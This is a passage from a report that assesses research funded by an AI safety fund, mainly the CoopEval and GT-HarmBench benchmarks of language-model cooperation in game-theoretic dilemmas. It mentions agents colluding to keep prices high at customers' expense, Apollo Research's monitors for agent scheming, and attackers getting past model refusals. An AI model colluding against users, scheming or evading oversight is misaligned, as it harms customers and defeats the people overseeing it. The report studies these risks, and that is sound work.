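Without special rules, the five newer models almost always chose the selfish option, whether or not they used step-by-step reasoning. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but in the public goods game it free-rode in about 80% of cases.

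Tewolde and colleagues had told each model to maximise its own points, which the selfish option does in a game played only once. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal. The newer result means that an agent with selfish instructions will probably act selfishly, but it doesn't show that models have become less cooperative by default.

The team then changed the rules in four ways. Agents could play the same partners repeatedly, see a new partner's record, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign a contract that moved points between players depending on what they did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone is selfish and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

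| Rules | Average payoff, equal mix of models | Average payoff after selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not measured |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | Not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

"Selection" is a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn more. Under the original rules, users left the few models that cooperated. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, they left the models that handled the rules badly, and cooperation became nearly universal.

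The poor results for reputation are the most surprising. Tewolde and colleagues proved that all these approaches can sustain cooperation among perfectly rational players who expect enough further rounds, yet the models cooperated less when they had more information about their partners' past. This is some evidence that people who design markets for AI agents can't rely on a detailed public record to keep the agents honest.

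None of the four approaches exactly matches the sanctioning named in the grant's title. Under repeated play, an agent can punish a partner by refusing to cooperate next time, and a contract can work like a fine, but CoopEval has no separate stage in which agents give up some of their own payoff to punish others. The team also warns that cooperation can amount to collusion. For example, two shopping agents that learn to keep prices high would be cooperating at their customers' expense.

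### GT-HarmBench: the same dilemmas with higher stakes

The lab's other benchmark, *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), puts similar games into realistic stories. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios, drawing on a public database of more than 1,600 AI risks and six classic games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up.

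GPT-5.1 also graded the scenarios, and the team kept 1,535 of the 1,816. This is weak quality control, because the model was checking its own writing. Two people classified a sample of 30 scenarios by game and agreed with each other on 26, which suggests that the underlying games are recognisable. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the stories are realistic.

Fifteen models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of scenarios. They did so in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas, where each side gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Results varied widely between models: 98% for Claude Opus 4.5, 84% for Llama 3.3 70B, 59% for GPT-5.2, 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

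A high score doesn't necessarily mean good judgement, because each model played against a copy of itself. A model that always cooperates would score perfectly in the prisoner's dilemma, even if a less cooperative opponent could exploit it. When different models played each other, the average score fell by 6 points, and the most cooperative models accounted for most of the drop. In the weapons example, a country that limits itself while its rival speeds up gets its worst possible result.

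The presentation of the game also mattered. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemma and showed only the payoffs, the models made the selfish choice about 91% of the time. This helps reconcile the two benchmarks, since many models cooperate when a story describes the consequences for other people and stop when shown only a table of points. A developer that used only one kind of test could badly misjudge how its agents behave.

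Cobben and colleagues also tried five ways of improving the outcomes by adding text to the scenarios. Adding a trusted mediator helped most, raising the share of best outcomes from 62% to about 93% across six models. Failures fell from 38% to about 7%, a reduction of about four-fifths. The researchers describe this as cutting failures by up to 31%, but 31 is the change in percentage points.

Part of that gain may come from models doing what the mediator recommends. CoopEval was a harder test in this respect because the models had to design the mediator. Contracts worked best in CoopEval but added only 3 points in GT-HarmBench, though the two kinds of contract differ. A CoopEval contract changes the payoffs, while a GT-HarmBench contract fixes the actions in advance.

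Fixed agreements even backfired in Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Models that were told the other driver would swerve often drove straight on, and crashes rose from 6% to 38%.

Anyone can download the code for both benchmarks, but some scores can no longer be checked because the providers of Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro withdrew those models before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their tests. The benchmark they used has also changed since its first release in February 2026. EuroSafe AI's *Multi-Agent AI Safety*, a web page listing the lab's research, still describes an older version with 2,009 scenarios, so people comparing results need to check which version each result comes from.

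### How much of the Toronto work belongs to the Fund?

The timing supports the papers' acknowledgements. GT-HarmBench tests Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025, the month of the award, so the team can't have finished its experiments before then.

But the Fund was one of many supporters. Jinesis AI Lab names ten major funders and reports CA$8 million in research grants since 2025, of which an average second-round grant would be roughly 8%. GT-HarmBench thanks seven sources of funding, as well as sponsors that provided computing and other resources, and CoopEval has a similarly long list. Nobody outside the lab can tell which experiments the Fund's money paid for, or whether they would have happened without it.

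Some of the Fund's donors also support this research directly. Schmidt Sciences contributed to GT-HarmBench, and Jaan Tallinn's donor-advised fund supported two of the CoopEval authors. Their money may have reached these papers both directly and through the Fund.

### Oversight, safeguards and monitoring

The Institute for Decentralized AI proposed "scalable, decentralized oversight" for networks of agents, which probably means dividing supervision among many overseers, with no central monitor. The Toronto results suggest a problem if the overseers are AI agents themselves. Checking others takes effort, so each agent may leave it to the rest, like the players who would rather not pay to punish others.

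FAR.AI's project aims to measure the "safety-adversary gap" named in its title, presumably the difference between what a language model does for an ordinary user and what a determined attacker can get from it. A reliable measure would fill in the missing results in ABC-Bench, where four models refused all or nearly all of the Screening Evasion samples. If those models are about as capable as Gemini at this task, it matters a great deal whether attackers can get past their refusals.

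Apollo Research is building monitors that look for signs of scheming in an agent's visible behaviour, without access to the model's inner workings.

The Forum has published no results from these three projects, including any figure for the gap that FAR.AI set out to measure.

### Which results can be linked to the Fund?

| Project | Public output | Link to the Fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University of Toronto | *CoopEval*, April 2026, with public code | Strong: the acknowledgements name the Fund |
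| University of Toronto | *GT-HarmBench*, February 2026, with public code | Strong: the acknowledgements name the Fund |
| University of Toronto | *Corrupted by Reasoning*, June 2025, with public code | Weak: same subject as the grant, but earlier than the award and no credit |
| SecureBio | *ABC-Bench*, June 2026; developers were using its tasks by May 2025 | Weak: similar subject, but started before the award and no credit |
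| Faculty AI, FutureHouse, California Institute of Technology | The Forum had announced none by August 2026 | Unknown |
| University of Illinois, Morgan State University, Nemesys Insights | The Forum had announced none by August 2026 | Unknown |
| Institute for Decentralized AI, FAR.AI, Apollo Research | The Forum had announced none by August 2026 | Unknown |

At least one of the 11 projects, Toronto's, has therefore published evaluations that anyone can run, with credit to the Fund. SecureBio's project would be a second if its grant helped pay for ABC-Bench, although outsiders would still need the team's help to run the Screening Evasion task.
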